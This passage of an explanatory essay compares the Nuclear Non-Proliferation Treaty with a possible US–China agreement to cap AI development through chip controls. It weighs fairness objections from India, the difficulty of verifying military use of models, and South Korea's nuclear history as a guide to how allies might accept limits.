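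The exceptions to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty are concentrated in the rivalries discussed here. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it and built nuclear weapons. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Iran is still a member, but its membership did not settle the dispute over its nuclear programme. The treaty probably helped limit the number of nuclear states, but it failed where governments faced a dangerous neighbour and thought a bomb would protect them.

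India has long called the NPT discriminatory because the treaty accepted China's weapons and would have denied India its own. It could make the same objection to an AI agreement that preserved the lead of the United States and China. The objection is stronger for AI in one respect, because a country denied advanced chips would lose medical, scientific and commercial uses as well as military ones. China would also find such an agreement awkward to defend. Its foreign ministry wants the United Nations at the centre of a fair system of AI governance, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ* (2026).

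But a cap that applied only to the United States and China would discriminate mainly against those two countries. It would become unfair to countries such as India or South Korea if the two powers used chip exports to impose the same limit on them without giving them a say. The two powers could offer access to their best models in return, much as the NPT offers civilian nuclear technology. This would be risky, because a model that finds flaws in a hospital's software can also find them in an enemy's air defences. Inspectors can measure uranium but would struggle to check how an army used a model on a closed network.

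The argument from computing power therefore holds for new frontier models but is weak for most of the AI that regional militaries use. Pakistan's attack drones depend more on human pilots than on data centres, and a North Korean hacker can work from a laptop. An agreement enforced through chip controls would restrain South Korea and India the most, because they have ambitious programmes and buy American hardware. It would restrain Iran and North Korea the least, because they already manage with little American hardware.

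South Korea has faced a similar choice over nuclear weapons. It began a secret weapons programme in the early 1970s, then joined the NPT in 1975 and, under American pressure, gave up a French plant for extracting plutonium. It has relied on American nuclear protection instead. To get South Korea to accept limits on its AI, the United States might have to promise it early access to American models, and South Korea would have to trust that the promise would hold in a crisis.
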